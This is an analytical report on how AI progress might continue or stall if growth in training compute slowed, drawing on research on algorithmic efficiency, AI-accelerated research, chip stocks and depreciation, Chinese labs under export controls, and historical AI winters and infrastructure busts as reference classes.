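Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill, describe an extreme case in which it would. Most researchers multiply the quality of algorithms, A, by training compute, T, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme case, algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them:

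capability = min(A, T) × T

The table compares the two formulas.

| A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

In the third row, algorithms improve a hundredfold and capability stays at 100. Doubling compute then quadruples capability. If real AI worked like this, a complete halt in compute growth would eventually halt progress, no matter how many researchers or AI systems worked on algorithms.

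Cunningham and colleagues use this case to show what could go wrong, but they say it may not apply, because developers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because they expected to do such runs. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of the compute they had, as university laboratories do now. Neural-network researchers did find useful methods with little compute between 1990 and 2012, though they later used faster machines to learn which ones mattered. Changing direction would take time, so progress might slow at first even if good small-scale methods exist.

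### Whether AI can speed up its own research enough

AI systems might speed up that search. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI research would keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and estimate its threshold from three quantities.

The first two quantities come from past data. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that a given percentage rise in research inputs eventually raises efficiency by the same percentage. They also estimate that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The remaining quantity, which nobody has measured well, is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity.

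Gains in efficiency would sustain themselves if each point raised productivity by at least about 15%, because a 1% gain would then lead to another 1% gain (0.065 × 15%), and so on. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises productivity by about 9%. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when its coding tool, Claude Code, came out. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold.

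At 9%, a 1% improvement would lead to a further 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on until the total reached about 2.4%. AI could therefore more than double the eventual benefit of each human improvement without making progress self-sustaining. That would be valuable in a slowdown, but the effect would fade unless something else kept growing.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues accept. It comes from staff judging their own productivity while using Mythos Preview, not the model at the end of the 16 points. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4× to 2×, which over 16 points would be 2–4% a point. But the figure is also rising, because newer models help researchers more.

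The threshold also depends on how fast efficiency and research inputs are growing. If efficiency is growing 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research inputs are still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research inputs have been growing faster than that, the threshold rises again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. So comparing 9% with 15% gives only weak evidence that AI research is not yet accelerating by itself.

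Even if AI research were fully automated, progress might not speed up, because new ideas could get harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 survey, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave 8%.

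### The companies' evidence of automated research

Anthropic has published the most favourable evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company found Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

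Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the public record of changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It reports that contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Other tests show clear limits. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, apparently because they had run out of easy improvements. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speed-up, and the returns on that spending diminished much more slowly.

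Automation may also help with only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps that each take 50 units of compute. If AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the run still takes about 50 units, so efficiency has roughly doubled and can't rise much further until the other step improves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making a model more efficient to run, and least with new designs that take a large training run to test.

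All this evidence comes from years when compute was growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. In a slowdown, labs would find it harder to get enough chips for both agents and experiments.

### Chinese laboratories under American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers' progress is a partial test of how well AI can advance with less compute. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The gap in total computing capacity available to Chinese and American developers may be smaller.

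Chinese developers have not always been far behind in capability. According to Epoch AI's article, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. This is only one case, and a company can match one model quickly but still trail the best systems by much longer.

Suppose a Chinese company has 7% of an American rival's compute and learns its methods immediately. It must still wait for better algorithms to cut the compute needed 14-fold. That takes about 2.4 years if the compute needed falls 3× a year, 14 months at 10×, and eight months at MIRI's upper figure of 60×. If Chinese companies regularly trail by only a few months, either catch-up progress is very fast or they have more compute than the data centre gap suggests.

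Copying could explain much of the speed. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 improvements in DeepSeek-V3 that Barnett catalogued. American and European researchers developed and published most of the others. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so five may overstate DeepSeek's share. Chinese companies can also train their models on the output of American models, and so benefit from compute that others paid for.

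Chinese companies' access to compute is also uncertain. They may rent chips in data centres abroad or buy smuggled ones, and neither would appear in a comparison of Chinese data centres. Barnett thinks that rival countries already have enough hardware to keep inventing, so export controls are unlikely to slow their algorithmic progress. DeepSeek's record suggests that it had plenty of compute for experiments. Four of its five improvements took around 10²³ FLOP each, roughly as much as the Chinchilla paper and far more than the GPT-2 cap would have allowed.

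Some of DeepSeek's work fits the idea that scarcity changes the direction of research. Its version of the mixture of experts saves computation, and its redesign of the transformer's attention mechanism reduces the memory a running model needs. But American companies also had reasons to save compute, so chip controls may not have caused this work.

The controls also leave Chinese developers with less compute than their American rivals, but their compute is still growing. Moody's expects the leading Chinese companies to more than double their spending in 2026. The Chinese developers' record is therefore better evidence about working with little compute than about working with slowly growing compute. In a worldwide slowdown, the leading American companies would also be short of new compute, and Chinese developers would have fewer models better than their own to learn from.

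## What computing capacity already built would still deliver

Better algorithms would probably make up for only part of the lost growth in compute, but developers would enter a slowdown with more chips than ever before and more on the way. How far AI could advance on that capacity would depend on how long the stock kept growing, how developers used it and how long the chips stayed worth running.

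### How the stock grows after purchases level off

Suppose that chip shipments have doubled every year until they reach 100 units, and that each chip lasts five years. The stock is this year's 100 units plus 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 from the four years before, or about 194. If shipments then stay at 100, only 6.25 units wear out in the next year, and the stock rises to 288. The number wearing out doubles each year after that, so the stock reaches 375, 450 and 500 over the next three years. It then stops growing, at about 2.6 times its starting level, because 100 units wear out for every 100 that arrive.

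New chips also improve, so the table repeats the example with each year's chips 1.4 times as powerful as the previous year's, and again with shipments halved to 50. It counts compute in units of one year-0 chip, so the starting stock is smaller in the columns with improving chips, because the older chips there are weaker.

| Years since growth stopped | Flat shipments, same chips | Flat shipments, better chips | Halved shipments, same chips | Halved shipments, better chips |
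|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | 155 | 194 | 155 |
| 1 | 288 | 293 | 238 | 223 |
| 2 | 375 | 484 | 275 | 316 |
| 3 | 450 | 746 | 300 | 441 |
| 4 | 500 | 1,095 | 300 | 597 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,532 | 250 | 766 |

If shipments stay flat and chips keep improving, the stock of computing capacity grows 7.1-fold in four years, which would have taken just under two years at the boom's rate of 2.8-fold a year. If shipments halve, the stock grows 3.9-fold, equal to about 16 months of growth at the boom's rate. If chips also stop improving, the stock peaks at 300, then shrinks as the boom's largest purchases are retired, but stays above its starting level.

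Whitfill and colleagues model a case in which chip shipments stay flat but the chips keep improving. A time horizon that doubled every seven months during the boom would take about 11 months to double in the first year and 21 months by the fifth. Capacity already bought would therefore soften the slowdown, but progress would still fall below its earlier trend within the first year.

Companies had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million would have been running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. New capacity would therefore keep coming online for a few months after sales stopped.

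Growth in chip sales has already slowed once. Epoch AI estimates that the compute added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and is now growing 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's computing power still quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), because the company was taking a larger share of the world's chips. The best score on the Capabilities Index rose faster after 2024 than before, but this does not show that progress can withstand a slowdown in compute growth, because the leading developers never experienced one.

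### Taking chips from other users

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, these five used about 38% of them. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and other kinds of AI, including the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see.

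The largest developers could therefore keep expanding their compute for a while after growth in the world's stock slowed. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies hold 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute every year while the stock triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the leading company's share grows 1.5-fold a year until the end of 2027. If the two companies' share kept growing at the rate in Epoch AI's example during the first year of flat shipments, their compute would grow about 2.5-fold while the world's grew 1.9-fold.

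Other users would have to give up those chips. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Buying a larger share also takes money that might not be available in a slowdown. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, while its revenue at the second-quarter pace is about $46 billion a year. Anthropic cannot easily leave most of its contracts, so the chips would probably arrive, but it would need investors or much higher revenue to pay for them.

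### How developers divide their compute

A developer with spare chips can train larger models, run more experiments or serve more users. The two companies with the best published figures have moved in opposite directions.

| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% |
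| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |

The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's estimates, which for 2024 combine about $5 billion of research and development compute with $1.8 billion of inference compute, a number taken from press reports. The Anthropic figures come from the company's filing for its share sale and count free use of Claude as serving users. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so its low share for serving users partly reflects a shortage.

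Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should generally use about equal amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose ten times as much training lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the inference. A company that uses 1,000 units of compute for training and 10 for inference could get the same performance from 100 units of each, about a fifth of the total. This gives developers a reason not to put all their chips into training during a slowdown, since doing so would weaken their service to customers.

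### Whether training runs still have room to grow

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year, faster than the stock of chips, for only one to two more years. If a company's stock grows 2.2-fold a year and its final training runs start at 10% of that stock, fivefold growth would bring them to 52% after two years and to more than the whole stock after three.

Developers don't seem to have used this room for larger training runs in 2025. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose to a projected $9 billion that year, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to scale up the later stages of training.

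The situation in 2026 is harder to judge because Anthropic reports final runs, experiments and internal use as a single total. Some of the spare compute has probably gone to AI agents instead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

Even if developers still have room to shift compute to final training runs, they can use that room only once. Suppose a company raises the share of its research compute that goes to final runs from 10% to 50%. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, this fivefold increase makes the company's time horizon about 2.1 times as long. But experiments fall from 90% of research compute to 50%, which slows algorithmic progress and eventually leaves the horizon about 22% shorter than it would have been without that slowdown. The net gain is about 1.6-fold,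 or five months of progress when horizons double every seven months. The gain may be smaller, because final runs probably already account for more than 10% of the operations.

Longer training runs would not help much either. They have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027, before a slowdown in 2028.

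### Cheaper models and slow adoption

AI use has much more room to grow than AI training. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a given score on a test has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score. Suppose an AI system costs $10 to do a task that a person does for $5. After one year at the slowest of those rates, the AI system would cost $1.11. Thousands of tasks could become cheaper to do with AI in this way without any improvement in the best model.

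In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold, presumably because of faster memory and better software. Only the software gains could continue on existing chips.

Users could get cheap models without relying on the leading companies. The best models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the leaders slowed down, the downloadable models would probably catch up, and anyone could run them on whatever chips they could afford. This competition would lower prices and developers' profits.

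Scientific papers show how far adoption of AI can trail its capability. In April 2026, 4% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% acknowledged using AI, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. These figures are too low because some authors use AI without saying so, but they suggest that many researchers have yet to adopt tools that already exist. Researchers are probably quicker than most companies to try new software, so the lag is probably longer elsewhere.

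Serving these users would be profitable at current prices. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers and took in $16.3 billion. After also paying for partner fees and marketing, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar, so it would have reason to keep its models running even if it stopped developing new ones. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so demand would have to fall a long way before chips stood idle.

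Prices might fall more slowly, however, because cheap models that learn from larger ones would eventually have less to copy. Economic effects could still grow for years after the frontier slows, but mostly by spreading abilities that the best models already have.

### How long AI chips stay useful

The dispute over depreciation is about how quickly owners should write off the cost of their chips. A company that spreads the cost of $6 billion of chips over six years records $1 billion a year. Over three years, it would record $2 billion a year, and its reported annual profit would be $1 billion lower. CoreWeave uses six years for its equipment, and Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) warns that new generations of chips could make older ones lose their economic value sooner.

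Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, cites figures showing that the rental price of an H100 fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, while owners were lengthening the useful lives they assumed for their chips in their accounts. This drop is strong evidence against the longer lives, but rental prices rose in 2026 even though the chips were older. Scarcity seems to affect a chip's value at least as much as age does, and a slowdown caused by weak demand would make chips less scarce.

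A chip remains useful when its rental price falls, because it still does the same arithmetic. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 12 cents an hour, compared with a rental price of a little over $2 in 2024. Owners also pay for cooling, staff and repairs, but the rental price could fall by well over half before switching the chip off saved money.

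A slowdown caused by a shortage of electricity would shorten the lives of existing chips. Nvidia's later GB200 chip does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100 on 1.4 times the power, so replacing H100s would give a site with a fixed grid connection about 75% more compute. An owner who can borrow but can't get more power will therefore retire old chips early. If the slowdown came from a shortage of money instead, owners would keep old chips running longer because they couldn't borrow to replace them.

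As long as chips keep improving, how long they last matters less than the dispute suggests. In the example with flat shipments and better chips, shortening chip life from five years to three would reduce the stock's growth over four years from 7.1-fold to 5.8-fold, because old chips provide only a small part of the total. If chips stopped improving, the same change would reduce growth from 2.6-fold to 1.7-fold, and the stock of three-year chips would stop growing after two years.

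Some chips also break. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, gives a failure rate of about 9% a year, based on a report by Meta. At that rate, about 62% of a group of chips would still work after five years without repairs or replacements.

### Debts, seized chips and unfinished sites

A company's debts affect who owns its chips more than whether anyone uses them. In *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, Kulp quotes Mark McDonald of Gartner, who expects a failing AI cloud company's assets to pass to new owners at a new price rather than disappear. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so even the failure of every small, indebted cloud company would affect a minority of chips.

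When xAI borrowed $5 billion in 2025, its lenders gained the right, if it defaulted, to take over Colossus, a group of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money. McNulty doubts that they would want to, because hardware and systems at that scale break constantly and the site's value depends on staff who know its quirks and might leave if xAI failed.

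Later contracts put more of the risk on the borrower. SpaceX is raising $43 billion for Nvidia chips through a five-year lease and must keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*. Some lenders still worry that SpaceX might put the chips into orbit, where nobody could reclaim them, but company executives say the chips will stay on Earth.

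A legal dispute that kept chips switched off would waste part of their short lives, as waiting for power does. Rails and fibre ducts, by contrast, could wait years for a new owner and lose little of their usefulness. Lenders therefore have a strong reason to settle quickly and keep the chips running. But customers might not be able to move their work elsewhere during a dispute. Greg Clark of GDT, an IT services company, told Kulp that spare capacity was very hard to find.

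Unfinished data centres would add no computing capacity until somebody equipped them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya expects some capacity to stand unused in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall*. If chips make up about 80% of a site's cost, as JPMorgan expects by 2031, a buyer who got an empty building for free would still have to raise that 80% while lenders were avoiding AI. Feeley thinks that sites with a power connection would keep their value better than the chips inside them, and that large companies with strong credit would buy the sites cheaply. Those buyers would avoid years of waiting for electricity, but they would have little reason to install new chips until demand justified them.

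## AI winters or infrastructure busts as the guide

Forecasters can predict what a compute slowdown would do to AI by modeling capability or counting the chips that would keep running, which psychologists call the inside view. They can also look at what happened in similar cases, which is the outside view. The outside view leads to very different forecasts depending on whether AI in the late 2020s is more like AI in the 1970s and 1980s or like railways and telecoms.

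### How the choice of cases affects a forecast

Reference-class forecasting is a systematic way of taking the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who did most to bring it into project planning, explains it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The forecaster looks at how a group of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out, then moves the original estimate towards the group's average and widens the range around it.

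The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, illustrated it with a team he had joined to write a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

Good records make the method much more useful. According to Collins's *The outside view*, Flyvbjerg's database of major projects shows that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. Planners have used the database for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. Nobody has a similar database of AI slowdowns.

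Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) reproduces an interview in which Kahneman asked whether a new film belongs with the director's earlier films or with other films of the same genre. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes a trade-off between the number of cases in a class and how closely they resemble the new one. Even in project planning, where cases are plentiful, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, find open questions about the method's validity and limits.

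With only a few cases, the choice between AI winters and infrastructure busts can determine the forecast. Suppose we want the probability that demand for AI would keep growing after investment collapsed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for small samples, adds one to the number of past cases in which demand kept growing and divides by the total number of cases plus two.

| Reference class | Cases in which demand kept growing | Estimated probability |
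|---|---|---|
| Lisp machines | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Railways and telecoms | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Railways, telecoms and Concorde | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| All four | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Kahneman advised using several reference classes. If they point to similar outcomes, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think harder. AI winters and infrastructure busts point to different outcomes, so the forecaster needs to work out which features of the past cases produced their outcomes and whether AI has those features now.

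### Six episodes and AI in late 2026

The table compares six historical cases with the present. For railways and telecoms, the first two rows give transport or network capacity instead of compute.

| | Cuts of 1966–1974 | Expert systems and Lisp machines | State programmes of the 1980s | Neural networks, 1990–2012 | Railways and telecoms | Processors after 2005 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
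| Compute compared with need | Far too little for vision | Enough for most rule-based programs | Hardware targets met, but methods lacking | Too little until graphics cards | Far more than customers needed | Enough for most programs | Too little for current demand; future need unknown |
| Growth in compute | About ×1.4 a year, but almost none at AI laboratories | About ×1.3 a year per dollar | Fast, through parallel machines | ×1.6–2 a year per euro, less on ordinary processors | Railways 22% a year; potential fibre capacity about ×4.7 | Gain per dollar fell from 48% to 8% a year | Chip sales ×2.5 a year |
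| Source of money | A few government agencies | Companies, investors and military grants | Governments and partner companies | Small grants | Shareholders and lenders | Sales to customers | Profits and, increasingly, debt |
| Paying users | Hardly any | Some, often disappointed | Hardly any | Few | Many, and growing | Many, and growing until 2011 | Many, and growing |
| Life of the assets | Short for computers | Short for Lisp machines | Short for computers, long for skills | Long for ideas | Decades for track and ducts | Longer as improvement slowed | Two to five profitable years for chips |
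| Cause of the fall | Critical reports and a change in American law | Weak products and cheaper rivals | Planned endings, budget cuts and officials' doubts | Difficulty training deep networks | Overbuilding on bad forecasts | Heat | No fall yet, but costlier borrowing |
| What continued | Some laboratories and projects | XCON and rule processing in databases | Parallel computing | Better methods | Traffic | Chip sales and growth in AI compute | Cloud revenue is still growing |

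AI now resembles railways and telecoms in its customers and financing, but its chips lose value almost as fast as Lisp machines did. None of the six episodes had AI's current combination of a capacity shortage and a large, growing number of paying customers. This combination makes a sudden loss of demand less likely, although the shortage would disappear if AI developers, who are among the biggest buyers of compute, ran out of money.

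The six columns also contain fewer than six independent cases. The state programmes and the expert-system companies worked on the same technology in the same years, and some of the money went to the same firms. The lean years for neural networks overlapped with the winter that followed. Only the processor episode began with slower growth in computing, and AI's own compute grew faster afterwards. So there is no historical example of an AI boom running into a compute slowdown. Counting cases can't narrow the probability much beyond the 33–75% range in the earlier table.

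### The case for using the AI winters

The strongest argument for using the AI winters as a guide is that AI researchers still have the same incentive to overpromise. Senator concludes that excitement about new possibilities overrode careful analysis in the 1980s. He remembers articles from those years implying that AI scientists were so scarce they could choose among sponsors, an attitude he thinks drove away many future sponsors. Goldman (2025), in *We’re not in an ‘AI winter’*, cites the journalist Jeremy Kahn's account that winters usually began when promising advances failed to deliver and funders lost faith, typically after both academic criticism and poor results in real use. Goldman adds that Elon Musk and other AI leaders still insist human-level AI is on the horizon.

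Research money and attention also follow fashion. Expert systems were a major subject at the AAAI conference in the early 1980s, but by 1990 a newer technique, case-based reasoning, dominated the conference. Expert systems disappeared from its paper titles, though they still appeared at a sister conference for working applications. If language models disappointed investors, researchers would probably move away from them just as quickly.

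A change of method need not bring a winter, however. Deep learning replaced older methods after 2012 while the field was attracting heavy investment. A review by Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank, summarised in Chinese in 张's *人工智能70年*, traces AI from symbolic logic through expert systems and statistical learning to deep learning and language models. Cox thinks another approach could eventually replace language models too.

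Cox also puts growth in training compute at about ×4 a year in the deep-learning era, compared with ×1.4 before. If AI spending stayed flat, compute purchases would again grow at roughly the older pace, but AI had both booms and winters at that pace.

AI also has many more customers to lose than it had in the 1980s, and they may react differently. Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester told Goldman that companies were adjusting their expectations, not abandoning AI. Steve Hall of ISG, a consultancy, called unfinished pilot projects normal testing and said it was "early spring" for AI. Both firms advise companies on technology, and both men spoke in 2025, before borrowing became more expensive for AI companies.

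Senator describes another way an AI winter could start. Competition leads companies to deploy AI carelessly, and a disaster follows. Governments then impose sweeping rules, and funding for both products and research dries up. None of the six episodes ended this way, so they are no guide to how likely it is.

### The case for using infrastructure busts

Railways, telecoms and present-day AI all have large revenue, private funding and customers who want the service. In the railway and telecom busts, people kept using what investors had paid for. Nothing on a similar scale happened in the AI winters.

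The telecom bust is the closer match in how companies pay for equipment. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, Onwurah (2026) draws on her time as an engineer at a failed telecom equipment company. Suppliers lent customers the money to buy their products, which made sales look stronger than they were. When a customer failed, the supplier lost both the loan and future orders. The equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their stock-market value. Onwurah sees similar circular deals in AI. Microsoft, for example, has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and also sells it cloud services.

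Even the railway comparison depends on the country. Shareholders paid for most of the British lines of the 1840s, and hardly any railway company went bankrupt. *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, uses the historian Richard White's work on the American transcontinental lines, which builders financed largely with bonds. Experienced railway managers warned early that there would never be enough traffic to repay the cost. The newsletter says that most lines went bust in the Panic of 1873. As AI companies borrow more, the American example fits them better, and it suggests more bankruptcies and changes of ownership than the British one.

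Deutsche Bank has studied a broader class, the shares of companies connected with 19 major technologies over two centuries. According to Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026), 8 of the 18 technologies with completed cycles had a shakeout, meaning a steep fall in share prices while companies left the industry. That is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 66%. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases are not independent; for instance, radio and aviation shares both crashed after 1929.

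Deutsche Bank's list is a fairer test than the railway and telecom examples. But the bank chose technologies that had transformed the economy, so the list can't show how often a heavily funded technology fails altogether, as Concorde did.

Nearly all the shakeouts also needed a recession or a credit squeeze to set them off. Deutsche Bank thought neither was imminent but advised investors to watch AI's borrowing. Three of its five warning signs are present for AI:

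- AI shares have doubled within two years.
- They have beaten the wider market by at least 50 percentage points over the same period.
- American share prices are more than 1.5 times their 20-year average relative to long-run earnings.

Four or five of the signs were present before the crashes of 1929 and 2000. But takeovers have usually increased 12 to 18 months before a shakeout, and no AI company has yet left Deutsche Bank's index through a takeover or bankruptcy.

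Deutsche Bank also found that shares connected with seven computing technologies, including semiconductors and the internet, typically peaked relative to the market about 5.4 years after the technology took off commercially. If AI took off with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that peak would come in spring 2028. But AI shares have lagged the market by 19.3% in their fourth year, so their best period may have ended early.

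Share prices are a poor guide to whether people will keep using a technology. Radio shares lost 97% of their value after inflation, internet shares 92% and personal-computer shares only 12%, yet all three technologies spread to most homes in rich countries.

The infrastructure class is much less informative about whether AI will keep improving, which is what many of its investors are paying for.

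### A bust in finance and a winter in research

AI winters and infrastructure busts may apply to different parts of AI. Finance could follow the infrastructure pattern, with bankruptcies, cheap capacity and growing use, while research on the most advanced models follows the winter pattern of falling budgets and departing staff. That could happen because the same investors and lenders now pay for both the infrastructure and the research.

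Neural-network researchers between 1990 and 2012 were hardly affected by crashes in other industries because they needed so little money. Today's leading developers run experiments and serve customers on the same kinds of chips, bought with money from the same investors. If money ran short, they would lose income immediately by cutting service to customers, whereas cutting research would save money at once and do its damage later.

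Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how deep the cuts might be. The company has revenue of about $46 billion a year. After paying the direct costs of finding and serving customers, it has about $30 billion left for research, staff, free use of Claude and everything else. Its five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year. Some of that compute would serve customers rather than research, but without outside money the company would have to give up much of its planned growth.

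Thirty billion dollars is still more than three times the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2025. A research winter on this scale would be a steep fall, but laboratories would still have far more money than AI researchers had in the 1970s or 1990s.

The telecom bust led to cuts in research even though internet traffic kept growing. After the crash, Lucent heavily cut research at Bell Laboratories, which it owned and where scientists had invented the transistor.

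One objection is that Google and Meta pay for much of their research from advertising and could hire people whom weaker companies laid off. But their spending on data centres has recently exceeded the cash left after running costs, so they could not protect every budget if lenders withdrew.

Competition could also discourage cuts. Downloadable models trail the best private ones by about four months, so a company that stopped research could quickly lose its lead. *The AI Trade is Done*, an opinion column in NDTV Profit, predicts that AI developers will become utilities, as railway and electricity companies did, and that the lasting profits will go to companies that use AI, as Coca-Cola and Pepsi profited from refrigeration. Utilities usually spend little on research, so this outcome would be better for customers than for people waiting for much more capable models.

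If AI followed this mixed pattern, customers would use AI more and prices would fall while developers laid off researchers and ran fewer experiments. Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute for research, training and internal work in the first half of 2026. A large fall in that share would be early evidence for the pattern if it happened during a funding shortage, but if money was plentiful, it would show only that the company had more customers to serve.

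### Who expects which outcome

People who expect a winter mostly think AI's methods are inadequate. William Eden and Sparks argued this in 2023 and 2024, citing unreliable systems and shrinking gains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds a financial argument. He told the *Financial Times* that the boom was a bubble built on unsustainable economics and technological dead ends, according to Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst*. Kahn saw "a few autumnal signs" in 2025 but did not predict whether a winter would follow.

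Market commentators more often look to railways and telecoms. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC, the US financial regulator, from 2021 to 2025, argues that investors pay for infrastructure before the revenue arrives and then cut back. In *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"* (Wilkins, 2026), he cites electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. He expects a recession to begin before the November 2028 election. According to CryptoPotato's *Former SEC Chair Warns When the AI Boom Will Cause a Recession*, he expects it to be about as large as the dot-com downturn and milder than the 2008 crisis, with neoclouds failing first and the major companies surviving. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, the telecom analyst Nandlall (2026) also uses the fibre bust as a guide and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy the assets cheaply.

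Other market analysts doubt that a crash is coming. Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research thinks the bubble is deflating without bursting, and notes that chipmakers' shares now cost less relative to earnings than the wider market does. Mint's *After the crypto crash, is Wall Street heading for another tech bubble?* reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, was trading at about 18 times expected earnings, close to its lowest ratio since 2020. When Deutsche Bank warned about high prices, it compared them with average earnings over the past ten years. Both findings can be true if analysts expect earnings to keep rising fast. But if those forecasts depend on continued AI spending, the low ratio is less reassuring.

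Dan Greenhaus of Solus Alternative Asset Management, whom Ma quotes, observes that new market highs followed every warning of the past three years. He is using failed warnings as a reference class. That class cannot include a correct warning until the boom has ended, so it will look reassuring until a crash.

Others expect slower progress without relying on past busts. The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model, and Epoch AI does so because large computers are taking longer to build.

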